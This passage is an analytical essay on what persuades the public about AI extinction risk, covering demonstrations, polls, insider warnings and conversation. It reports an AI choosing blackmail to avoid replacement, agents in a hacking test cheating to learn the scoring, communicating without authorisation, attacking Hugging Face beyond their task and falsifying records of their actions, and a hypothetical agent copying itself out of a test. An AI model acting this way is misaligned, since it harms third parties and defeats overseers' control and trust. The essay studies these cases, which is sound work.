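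It isn't obvious what should count as success in such a survey. CivAI doesn't recommend particular policies, and Hiregowdara told Pluribus News that he wanted policymakers to act on the actual state of the technology instead of an outdated impression. By that standard, a good demonstration would leave legislators better able to say what AI can and can't do, though it might also make some of them calmer.

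These demonstrations also mostly show people misusing AI. A legislator who hears a colleague's cloned voice read out a false statement may want a law against deepfakes. By May 2025, 25 states had already passed laws on deepfakes in elections, and more than half had passed laws on intimate deepfakes. Such laws may be worth having, but they wouldn't help anyone regain control of an AI system.

### A model that chooses blackmail

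Another CivAI demonstration, *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure*, is closer to existential risk. The visitor follows an AI agent called Alex as it works through the email of an invented company. At 4:53 p.m., Alex reads that the new chief technology officer plans to delete and replace it at 5:00. Other emails reveal that he is having an affair. The visitor then reads the model's reasoning as it considers its options and decides to blackmail him.

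The scenario comes from *Agentic misalignment*, a study in which the AI company Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers in fictional companies. The researchers gave the models only harmless business goals, but Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that some models chose blackmail nearly every time. Blackmail occurred with all eight goals the researchers tried, and many models resorted to it even without a goal. CivAI takes this to mean that the threat of replacement was enough to cause the blackmail.

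The 96% blackmail rate is very weak evidence of how models would behave in ordinary offices, because it is the share of runs of a single scenario that the researchers designed to make harm look like the only way out. CivAI explains this to visitors and adds that models at the time generally preferred an ethical solution if they had one. Futurism called some of the constraints "wildly unrealistic and arbitrary" but still thought the behaviour showed a real danger.

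Newer models make the demonstration harder to use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in autumn 2025, did not blackmail anyone. However, their written reasoning showed that they recognised the scenario as a test, so their good behaviour might not carry over to real work. A visitor could easily conclude that Anthropic had fixed the problem, and a campaigner would then have to explain this possibility, which is much less vivid than a blackmail threat.

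Hou and colleagues' Doomsday packet, which included a report on the simulated blackmail, lowered readers' confidence in safety testing. This is the closest thing to a measurement of the demonstration's effect, but the packet's two other texts may have contributed to the drop. Reading about blackmail may also affect people less than watching a model choose it.

### Why an expert may be unmoved

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who considers extinction a serious risk, has explained why demonstrations often fail to persuade people who understand the technology. Byrnes imagines an optimist who reasons like this:

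1. An AI system follows its code and training, so anyone who understands them well enough can see why it behaved as it did.
2. Behaviour that a person could have predicted gives that person no reason to change their mind.
3. A demonstration of bad behaviour therefore gives a person with this understanding no reason to worry.

A programmer might say it was unsurprising that Alex's model wrote a blackmail note when given a secret and a deadline, because it had learned from human writing, which is full of people using secrets to save themselves.

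The second step is correct if the person thought the behaviour equally likely whether AI was dangerous or safe. Suppose the programmer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and thinks a model would be 95% likely to choose blackmail here whether or not AI will eventually cause one. The result is not evidence for either possibility, so the estimate should stay at 10%.

Suppose a colleague also starts at 10%, but thinks blackmail would be 50% likely if AI is on course for catastrophe and only 10% likely if it isn't. The colleague's new estimate should be (0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 36%. Both have watched the same demonstration, and both have responded rationally to it. (These numbers are invented, and few people would be so precise.)

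The first step is weaker, because being able to explain something afterwards is different from having predicted it. Byrnes notes that an algorithm's behaviour tends to feel obvious in hindsight, even to people who wouldn't have guessed it. One reader replied that every professional software developer they knew had been very surprised by some supposedly well-known algorithm. Modern AI is even harder to predict, because engineers write the program that trains a model but not the rules it learns. A demonstrator could ask the audience to write down what they expect before running the demonstration. Anyone who predicted blackmail would then have good reason to be unimpressed.

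Byrnes suggests conceding the point to such people. Some people underestimate the risk because they are wrong about how algorithms behave, others because they are wrong about how people or institutions behave, and many haven't thought the subject through. A demonstration like Alex's can correct only mistakes about algorithms, such as the belief that an AI system with a harmless goal would never deliberately hurt anyone. An expert who never believed this learns nothing from the demonstration, and the conversation should move on to whatever the expert does dispute. Byrnes would ideally support the demonstration with quotations from people who had made the claim it disproves, which would also show that someone held that view.

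One sceptical reader accepted this as a tolerable caricature of their position. They said they would change their mind if a system that had learned only to predict text produced, unprompted, a hostile agent that broke out. Seeing an AI system pursue a goal that somebody had given it would never persuade them, so a campaigner would waste time by showing this reader more demonstrations like Alex's.

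Another reader was more hopeful and compared demonstrations to showing a handgun to someone who has never seen one. The person may understand the chemistry and still laugh at the idea that a small piece of metal could hurt them from a distance, until somebody shoots an apple out of their hand. Byrnes agreed that this would work on some people, but pointed out that others think nobody would be stupid enough to switch on a deadly AI system, or that a government would step in. No demonstration could prove them wrong unless it killed people.

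### Which doubters a demonstration can reach

In the same discussion, a reader distinguished between people who doubt that AI will become powerful, people who doubt that it will have bad aims, and people who doubt that it could take over. The table expands on this distinction.

| What the person doubts | A typical belief | What might change it | What the person could still say |
|---|---|---|---|
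| Capability | Human-level AI is a thousand years away | AI doing something they thought was impossible | "It's clever, but why would it hurt us?" |
| Misalignment | A truly intelligent machine would realise that it should be kind | A model choosing to do harm without instructions | "That one wasn't intelligent enough." |
| Takeover | People will always be able to keep AI under control | Nothing that anyone could safely stage | "We stopped it, didn't we?" |

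The reader thought that ChatGPT had changed the minds of many people who doubted AI's capabilities and made them worry more. The British experiment suggests that people don't always worry more when they come to see AI as more capable.

CivAI's fraud demonstrations are mainly useful for people who doubt what AI can do. An election official who sees a convincing fake of their own face learns that AI can do this now, but not what AI would do without a fraudster behind it. The blackmail demonstration is better suited to people who doubt that AI could be misaligned. Someone who doubts that AI could take over can watch both demonstrations and still consistently hold that view, because Alex, the AI in the blackmail demonstration, threatened one executive in a fictional company, and its operators could have turned it off at any time.

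Colin doesn't fit any of the three categories. He already accepts a ten per cent chance of catastrophe, so he needs no proof that it is possible. If CivAI cloned his voice and used it to order his staff to pay a false invoice, he would probably be shaken and remember it for years. But he would then worry about invoice fraud rather than catastrophe.

### Hard cases

In 2023 somebody gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity and published its attempts. Someone who doubts misalignment can fairly reply that it was trying to do what it had been told. ChaosGPT is better evidence that some people are foolish enough to give an AI system such a goal. In a CivAI demonstration, a little extra training on bad data makes a model malicious. This case falls between ChaosGPT and Alex, because a person has to choose the data but doesn't tell the model to behave badly.

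The reader who distinguished the three kinds of doubter particularly disliked demonstrations in which people tell an AI system to misbehave, partly because tests can cause accidents. The Chernobyl disaster, for example, happened during a safety test. AI companies had the same problem in 2026, when several of their systems broke into real organisations during cybersecurity tests.

Nobody told the model, Alex, to blackmail anyone, but researchers invented the affair, the deadline and the lack of alternatives. One clear case is enough to refute the belief that an AI system with a harmless job will *never* choose to hurt a person, however artificial the circumstances. But judging whether it will *hardly ever* do so in practice requires knowing how often such circumstances arise, which the demonstration doesn't show.

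An accident that harms nobody is even harder to interpret. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test on a Saturday and copies itself to a stranger's server, and engineers find and delete the copy on Monday. Someone worried about AI will say that the safeguards failed, while someone who doubts an AI takeover will say that people noticed in time. Which interpretation is better supported depends on why the engineers looked. If an alarm alerted them, the doubter has a point, but if someone happened to be checking the server for another reason, the copy could easily have gone unnoticed for longer. News reports often leave out this kind of detail.

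Near misses can still have large effects. People had feared nuclear weapons since 1945, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union didn't agree to ban most nuclear tests until 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. But the crisis frightened the leaders who had to manage it, and their position was very different from that of a member of the public reading about a software breach.

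### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most detailed account of the July 2026 break-in is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking ability. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and many of the agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

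Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another posted more than 70,000 messages and files to an unauthorised message board in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test would be scored. The Decoder had earlier reported that the agents were trying to steal the answers, so people who read only the first news stories may be slightly wrong about the motive.

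METR also found that agents joined the attack although they recognised it went beyond their assigned tasks. Some looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so the exact figures are less certain than the general account.

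The break-in answers some objections that a staged demonstration can't, because researchers didn't invent the victim. It also showed people who doubt AI's capabilities that hundreds of AI agents could organise joint projects, which is far more than a chatbot does when it answers questions. For people who doubt that AI systems will be misaligned, the evidence is good but incomplete. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI had told them to hack something, so the sceptic who replied to Byrnes could say that AI systems with a goal had once again pursued it. However, the agents knew they were exceeding their task, which makes it harder to blame the attack on a misunderstanding.

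People who doubt that AI could take over might see the attack as evidence for or against their view. It wound down when many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR didn't know why so many had stopped then. The end of the attack therefore doesn't show that people were in control or that the agents could have gone on indefinitely.

The break-in is also evidence about how institutions behave. According to the Reuters report *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), neither company knew about the break-in at first. This gives anyone who assumed that a leading AI company would immediately notice its systems attacking another firm a reason to reconsider. Byrnes thought a demonstration could also address how institutions behave, but it would have to be a different kind from demonstrations about algorithms.

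By 1 August newspapers were also reporting that Anthropic's Claude had hacked three organisations during testing, and a few days later the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed further breaches, according to coverage on CivAI's press page. In September, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more websites for unauthorised communication. Reporters repeatedly asked CivAI to comment on the incidents, although its demonstrations had mostly been about people misusing AI. The Decoder reports that METR had recorded dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, most of them presumably unknown to the public.

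Even a widely reported incident may not mean much to someone like Colin. He hears that AI agents have attacked a company he doesn't know during a test he can't picture. One American broadcaster used the words "more crazy and sci-fi" in a headline about it, which is unlikely to persuade someone who already associates the risk with science fiction. He may also blame OpenAI for carelessness, which could make him want stricter rules for AI companies without making him any more afraid of AI.

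### Opinion before and after

A real incident would be a good natural experiment if pollsters had asked the same question just before and just after the public learned of it, and nothing else had happened in between that could affect the answers. No published poll appears to meet these conditions. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed Americans on 22–28 June, about a week before the agents' test began, and found young adults increasingly worried about AI taking jobs. This survey would be a good baseline if Pew had repeated the questions in August. Comparing it with another pollster's later survey would not work, because the questions would be worded differently.

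Several organisations repeated their own questions. Reuters and Ipsos asked about AI's impact on society in August and September. Bentley University and Gallup (2026), whose figures Semafor reported, ask each year whether AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University Poll asked a similar question in March and September. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* compares August 2026 with late 2024.

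| Survey | Answer | Earlier | Later | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and Gallup, from Semafor | AI does more harm than good | 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 | Mostly the year before the break-in |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | About the same in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 | The whole summer |
| Reuters and Ipsos, from *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 | News after the first disclosures |
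| Rutgers | Angry about AI | 19% in late 2024 | 30% in August 2026 | Nearly two years |

The Reuters and Ipsos figures are the closest together, and 39% was the highest since the series began in March. But with about 1,250 people in each poll, a difference of three points or more would appear about one time in eight even if opinion hadn't changed. Both polls were also taken after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the August figure should already include any immediate effect on opinion.

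Opinion was already worsening before the incidents. The Bentley and Gallup figure rose by eight points in a year, or about two-thirds of a point a month, and the results were public by the end of July. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll also reported that Americans' views of AI were getting worse. If the Reuters and Ipsos figure had been rising at the same rate as Bentley and Gallup's, roughly two-thirds of a point of its three-point rise would have happened without any new incident. This is only a rough guide because the questions were different.

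The Quinnipiac comparison spans the break-in, the other disclosures and the September warnings, and shows hardly any change, which is some evidence against a large effect on people's general view of AI. It doesn't rule out an effect on worry about losing control, because the question was about everyday life, and someone could become much more afraid of rogue agents while still expecting AI to help with everyday tasks. CBS News asked a more relevant question in September, about AI models harming people on their own, but it doesn't appear to have asked this before the summer.

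Other news makes it hard to say what caused any change. At the end of July, around the time people were learning about the break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic asked the US government to consider slowing down AI development. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction, and data centres were an issue in the midterm election campaign. In *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Someone who became worried that summer could have been responding to the break-in, the companies' warnings or both. The causes also overlap, because people issuing warnings could cite the incidents.

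Daily data on Google searches could help separate these events, but the search data that Trippenbach and colleagues published ended in September 2025, and nobody appears to have published a similar analysis for the summer of 2026. Pollsters may have better evidence without realising it, if a survey was under way when OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Researchers could then compare people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after. They would have to check that the two groups were otherwise similar, since people who answer promptly may differ from those who need reminding.

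The incidents had not made AI a leading national problem by late August. On 21–24 August, Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 Americans to choose the most important problem facing the country. AI was not among the 14 named answers, and only 7% chose "other", which covered all unlisted problems. Some people who were worried about AI may have chosen "economy, unemployment, and jobs", which came first with 22%, but anyone whose main fear was losing control of AI would have had little choice except "other".

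## Who delivers the warning: news outlets, experts and company insiders

Colin could hear the same warning about AI from a famous scientist, from a newspaper he has read for thirty years, or from a fellow manager who runs the garden centre in the next town. The scientist is the most likely to get his attention. He may find the newspaper more credible because he knows its record. The manager knows no more about AI than he does, but she could show him that people like him worry about it.

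Millions of people can see a warning without believing it, and someone can believe it but still assume that worrying about AI is for other people. View counts measure only attention and questions about trust measure only credibility, so neither shows whether people feel that others like them share the worry.

### Two early studies of news coverage

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival, tested news coverage of AI risk in December 2022. It showed 500 Americans and Dutch people one of ten articles or videos, with 50 people per item. Before and after seeing the item, participants listed events that could cause human extinction within a century, in order of likelihood, and estimated the chance that AI would do so.

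Afterwards, an average of 40% of participants had added AI to their list or moved it up, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on the item. The mean risk estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, about five times the rise in AI Impacts' poll two years later. A whole article or video may be more persuasive than a short paragraph. ChatGPT was also only weeks old, so more people would have been hearing the argument for the first time.

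The list question is a weak measure because people who have just watched a video about AI causing extinction can easily add AI to a list of extinction risks without changing their minds. The researchers also counted only people who moved towards concern and treated those who moved the other way as unchanged. By that rule, AI Impacts could have reported that its arguments worked on 20% of readers without mentioning the 15% who lowered their estimates. A reader suggested comparing the average estimates before and after instead, which would count changes in both directions.

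The Observatory did not check how long the effect lasted, but cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. That now looks optimistic, since only about 5% of the human persuaders' effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' study remained after several months.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven items from five outlets, again with 50 people per item. This time it also asked how concerned people were, on a scale from 0 to 10.

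| Item | Added AI or ranked it higher | Rise in mean risk estimate | Rise in mean concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *Time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| *Time*, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | Between 30% and 48% | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | About 30% | About 8 points | 0.7 |
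| Fox News article | About 30% | About 4 points | 0.9 |

More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*. For Fox News, the figure was 62% among those who saw its video and 55% among those who read its article. The researchers concluded that coverage in reputable outlets has more effect.

The two studies also measured how readily AI came to mind as a likely cause of extinction. Before seeing any coverage, 6.9% of the first sample listed AI, compared with 12.3% of the second, surveyed in April 2023. That is a rise of 78%, although the Observatory's summary gives it as 178%. The researchers attribute the rise to publicity about ChatGPT, which at least 80% of the second sample had heard of. With samples of this size, the difference is probably not due to chance, but the first sample was partly Dutch and the second entirely American, so some of it may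 be a difference between countries.

### Whether trust made the difference

With 50 people, the figure for a single item could easily be 14 percentage points too high or too low. But about 49% of the 200 people who saw the first four items in the table moved AI up their list, compared with about 30% of the 100 who saw Fox News. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, although this comparison leaves out the second *Time* article.

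But the outlets also published different things. Of two articles in *Time*, Yudkowsky's raised the mean estimate by 11 points and Barten and Yampolskiy's by only 4, and trust in the outlet can't explain that difference. Fox News' video raised the estimate twice as much as its article did. These gaps are as large as most of the gaps between outlets. The Observatory notes that the CNN and CNBC items and one of the *Time* articles featured famous people or professors, and that longer articles tended to have more effect. A long interview with a professor on CNN differs from a short Fox News article in at least three ways, and the study can't show which of them mattered.

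Even if nobody responded to coverage from an outlet they distrust, trust would account for only about 14 of the 19 points between Fox News and the others. This rough estimate assumes that 60% of those who trust an outlet respond to its coverage, so 49% of people respond if 82% trust the outlet, and 35% respond if 58% trust it. People may also have said that they trusted an outlet because they had just found its article convincing.

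The participants came from Prolific's panel. A commenter on the first study warned that the panel's members are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Unsurprisingly, they trusted CNN more than Fox News. Fox News' regular viewers might well reverse that ranking, so the study doesn't show that Fox News is a poor place to reach conservatives.

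The studies also had no control group. A better experiment would randomly assign readers to three groups. Two would read the same article, one under the name of *The Economist* and the other under Fox News, and the third would read something unrelated. If the true figures for the two outlets were 50% and 40%, the researcher would need about 390 people per outlet to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

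### Speakers, videos and books

In the Observatory's first study, videos did better than articles by an average of 4.8 percentage points, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. The speaker may also have mattered. One of the most effective videos was a CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking. One commenter attributed its success to Hawking's reputation as a genius and said that, unlike Elon Musk or the YouTuber PewDiePie, he didn't divide people politically. Another thought reputation couldn't explain it and credited the smooth delivery of James Barrat, an author who also appeared in the clip. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't tell from one clip which is right.

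Field's experiment on AI researchers comes closer to testing the effect of the messenger, because it randomly assigned passages by different authors. But the passages also made different arguments, so the computer scientist Stuart Russell may have convinced readers most because of who he was or because he argued well. Researchers could separate these explanations by attributing the same passage to Russell, an AI company's chief executive, a bishop and a senator, and showing each version to a different group. They would need a senator from each party, because a Republican voter may discount anything a Democrat says. To avoid false attribution, they would also need the speakers' permission or a statement that all of them had signed.

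Books are harder to test than passages because readers choose them. At the Harvard event, Kestin and Soares measured how an evening's discussion of a book affected people who had chosen to attend, not the effect of reading the book. A researcher could post a book about AI risk to 1,000 people chosen at random and a gardening book to another 1,000, but many would never open their copy. If 30% read the AI book and their risk estimates rose by 10 points, the average for everyone who received it would rise by only 3. Comparing only the people who finished each book would give a larger difference, but people who choose to finish a book about extinction are not typical. With estimates as varied as those in the earlier studies, detecting a rise of 3 points would take about 1,100 people in each group.

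Films and online videos are easier to test, since most people will watch for twenty minutes if a researcher pays them. But this makes the results less useful to film-makers, who have to attract viewers without paying them. A video that raises viewers' estimates of AI risk by 5 points but reaches 10,000 people may do less than one that raises them by 1 point and reaches a million. Researchers who measure only the effect on people paid to watch will tend to recommend videos that are persuasive but too dull to attract an audience.

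### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and posted his reasons on X. His warning got far more attention than any researcher could arrange. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate rather than fake. Coxon also argued that researchers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone.

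Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems share human aims, replied within about a day that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. In the same exchange, he called the risk from current models low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026).

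MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, reported 104 million views. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several views, and many of those people will have scrolled past. The main polls took place in the United States, and most of the people who saw the posts will have lived elsewhere.

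Conservative and mainstream outlets both covered the story. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and McGreevy's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026), published by Fox Business, have almost the same headline. The polls began less than a week later.

| Date in September 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Coxon resigns |
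| 8–9 | Hubinger replies, and news outlets report both posts |
| 10 | Townhall, a conservative site, questions the story behind the resignation |
| By 12 | Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls on the top American AI companies to slow down together; Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorse the idea |
| 13–15 | Public First conducts its poll for Politico |
| 18–21 | YouGov conducts a poll on the benefits and risks of AI |
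| 22 | Reuters and Ipsos publish their monthly poll |
| 24–27 | Quinnipiac conducts its poll on AI and human survival |

### What the polls can show

A pollster could show that the warnings changed opinion only if it had also asked the same question shortly before 8 September. Politico, YouGov and The Argument all asked about extinction, but their questions were too different to compare.

In YouGov's October 2025 survey for Yahoo News, 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, SmarterArticles reports. So Coxon was warning people about something most of them already said was likely when asked. The fact that people inside the companies agreed may have been bigger news than the danger itself.

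Reuters and Ipsos asked about AI's impact on society in both August and September. Negative answers rose three points, but the rise could be due to chance. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports that in September only 11% thought the impact was positive. About half were unsure or didn't answer, even after two weeks of alarming news.

A small national change can reflect a larger effect on the people who heard the warnings. Suppose a third of Americans heard about Coxon or Hubinger, and one in ten of them changed their minds as a result. The national figure would rise by about 3 points, the same as if everyone had heard and only one in thirty had changed their minds. Pollsters could distinguish between these cases by asking respondents whether they had heard about the resignation, but people who follow AI news were probably more worried to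 begin with. A better method would be to survey the same people before and after, then compare the change among those who had heard with the change among those who hadn't.

The polls show that the many warnings from inside the industry didn't lead most people to dismiss the danger. But the polls can't separate the effect of those warnings from the effect of the summer's break-ins.

### "Experts say" and a named insider

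In AI Impacts' poll, the appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument at raising risk estimates. Two years later, one expert's estimate made headlines around the world. These results can both be true because the poll paid people to read the argument, so it didn't have to attract their attention. A resignation makes news because it involves a person, a quarrel and a sacrifice, but people who click on the story may be no more persuaded than the poll's readers were.

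The numbers were also different. AI Impacts' text gave 5% as the top of the experts' usual range, which may have pulled down the estimates of the many readers who had started higher. The median reader began at 11%, and in the Observatory's first study the average before reading was 13.5%. Suppose readers move halfway from their own estimate to the top of the experts' range. Someone who starts at 1% will go up to 3%, and someone who starts at 24% will come down to 14.5%. If more people start above 5% than below it, quoting the experts will lower the average, even though every reader has taken them seriously.

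Hubinger's figure is at least twice as high and covers only ten years. Someone who had put the risk at 13.5% over a century could accept his estimate and keep their own only if they assumed that most of the century's risk falls in the first decade. Many people would find it more natural to raise their estimate. Colin, who has always said ten per cent, might feel that an expert had confirmed it and carry on as before.

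People may also believe Coxon because he left a well-paid industry, whereas an expert who answers a survey loses nothing by saying 5%. His departure is a good reason to think he meant what he wrote, but a weaker reason to think he was right, because journalists report on the one employee who resigns and not on the many who stay.

Suppose a company has 2,000 employees. If its work is safe, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning publicly over extinction in a given period, and if its work is dangerous, the chance is 3 in 1,000. Any particular employee is then three times as likely to resign if the work is dangerous. But the chance that *at least one* of the 2,000 will resign is about 86% if the work is safe and almost 100% if it is dangerous. Someone who began with a 10% estimate that the work was dangerous should raise it to only about 11% on learning that there had been such a resignation.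 If they learned that six people had resigned, when they would have expected two from a safe company, they should raise it a good deal more. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out what the person who resigned actually knew.)

Hubinger leads the relevant research, so he wasn't picked out of thousands of employees in the same way. His estimate would have been informative even if it had been 0.1%. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety, so the head of a safety team is not a neutral judge either. Stanciuc's article treats his figure as a personal estimate. It isn't the result of a calculation that another scientist could check, and another expert in the same job might have given a very different figure.

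### The suspicion that it is marketing

When an AI company warns that AI could destroy humanity, it also implies that its product is extremely powerful. The quarter of Americans who told Politico's pollsters that such warnings were marketing had some reason to think so. MPR News reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public that September, and the belief that their technology is so powerful could make those shares more appealing.

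The suspicion that warnings are advertising fits some better than others. Amodei asked rival companies to slow down together, which would put Anthropic at little disadvantage to its competitors and might help it if it was ahead. Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence is much harder to explain as an advertisement. The suspicion also fits Coxon's warning less well, because Coxon no longer had a product to sell.

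Distrust of the companies was already high. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reported in August that more than three-quarters of young Americans didn't trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and about 70% said the same of Altman. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), said that only 15% of the almost 52,000 Americans in an Anthropic survey trusted AI companies to manage what they were building.

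This is consistent with the finding that half of Americans thought AI leaders were sincere. Someone can believe that Amodei is honestly afraid of AI and also think he is irresponsible to build it, which is roughly what Coxon alleged. Distrust also doesn't necessarily weaken a warning. A person who wouldn't believe a tobacco company that called its cigarettes safe might well believe one that called them deadly, because the admission is against its interests.

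Anyone still working at these companies faces the awkward question of why they don't stop. They usually answer that a less careful competitor would take their place. That may be right, but it takes some explaining, and a listener who hears only the warning may reasonably decide that people who expected a catastrophe would behave differently. Coxon avoided the problem by leaving. Anyone who cites an insider to an unconcerned audience should probably be ready for the question.

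A messenger whom people distrust can still affect what they want done. In the Reuters and Ipsos poll, 73% were worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. According to International Business Times, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad. A person can hold both opinions because they believe the warnings, or because they don't trust the people giving them at all. Distrust may build support for independent inspectors as well as belief in the warnings does, but it won't make people more worried about extinction.

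### People like oneself

The warnings of September came almost entirely from people who work in AI, and few Americans would see a 27-year-old who trains models in San Francisco as someone like them. If people's concern depends partly on whether their own group seems worried, this may help explain why American conservatives were no more concerned about AI ending humanity in 2026 than in 2023, while liberals had become much more concerned. Conservatives could read about Hubinger's estimate on Fox Business. But within two days Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, told Townhall's readers that the story had become "a lot more complicated", and President Trump dismissed warnings about extinction.

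That explanation is only a guess. The gap between the parties had opened before September, and it could have other causes, such as different views about regulation or competing with China. Conservatives may also have heard warnings from their own side, since Musk was among those calling for a slowdown.

An inexpensive experiment could test whether learning what people like them think changes how much people worry about AI. The Express Tribune reports that 60% of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, which many of them might not guess. A researcher could tell this figure to a randomly chosen half of a sample of Trump voters, and tell the other half something true but irrelevant about their fellow voters. Everyone would then say how much they worried about AI and how high they ranked it. The message would contain no argument and no expert, so any difference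 between the groups would come from learning what their fellow voters thought. The same experiment would work with gardeners, churchgoers or parents of young children, if someone had first surveyed a representative sample of them.

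## One-to-one conversation, with people and with chatbots

In a conversation, the speaker can ask what the other person doubts, while the writer of a newspaper article has to guess and give every reader the same argument. Suppose four people dismiss AI risk. One thinks AI will never be very capable, another that it would have no reason to do harm, another that people could switch it off, and the last that hospital waiting lists matter more. A leaflet with room for one reply would leave three of these objections unanswered, but someone who talked to each person for ten minutes could answer all four.

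Colin would need a different conversation. If the manager from the next town asked for his opinion before arguing, she would learn that he already believes the risk is real, and she could ask why it doesn't bother him.

Gordon Pennycook, a Cornell psychologist, similarly told Neuroscience News that people who try to debunk a conspiracy theory usually have to guess what believers think, whereas a chatbot can respond to each person's own reasons. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 US adults, days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. People who discussed their theory about the attack with a chatbot believed it less afterwards than people who had read a fact sheet or chatted about something irrelevant. The difference was moderate, at 0.38 standard deviations. This may be because the chatbot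 tailored its replies to each person, but it may also have given people more information than the fact sheet did.

Knowing which step of an argument someone rejects doesn't always help to persuade them. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 sceptics, most with excellent forecasting records, spent eight weeks in 2023 discussing AI with 11 experts worried about it. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They disagreed partly about whether the world can change quickly and how far to trust an argument with many steps. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses podcast interviews with prominent optimists and pessimists about AI, likewise traces the disagreement mainly to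 forecasts and ideas about cause and effect, not to moral values. Colin hasn't studied the subject as closely as these people and might be easier to persuade.

### "Every new technology was feared"

Wilson, whose pilot study reported that 79% of readers became more concerned, also tried to persuade friends and family in person. Many of them said that people always predict disaster from new technology and it never comes. Wilson replied that no law of physics or biology guarantees that humanity will survive, and found that this made some less sceptical.

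That reply works against someone who thinks catastrophe is impossible, but a careful sceptic needn't believe that. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's results pointed out that nobody has built a technology that could kill everyone, or supply chains that could run without people. On this view, history shows that such things are rare and difficult, so anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why. Another reader added that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong.

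Suppose people feared that each of 50 earlier technologies would end humanity, and none did. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple rule for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened. Here, the rule is to add one to the number of catastrophes and divide by the number of technologies plus two. That gives a rough estimate of 1 in 52, or about 2%, for the chance that the next technology will end humanity. With 1,000 earlier technologies, the chance would be about 0.1%, the same as the sceptics' initial estimate. The track record therefore suggests a low risk, but how low depends on which technologies count as comparable.

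The worried experts thought the best comparison for AI was the arrival of a more intelligent species, not past technologies. They pointed out that less intelligent species often die out when this happens, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. The record of past technologies also can't include one that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it.

Wilson also replied that the world avoided nuclear disaster partly because people worried about it. Some fears look like false alarms only because they led to precautions. But this argument is much stronger for nuclear weapons than for railways, since panic about railways was not what kept humanity safe from them.

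These replies can reasonably move a listener from "never" to "rarely". To persuade the listener further, the speaker has to explain why AI is more like a rival species than like earlier technologies such as the railway. The usual explanation is that AI can pursue its own goals, which raises the other common objection.

### "A machine has no desires"

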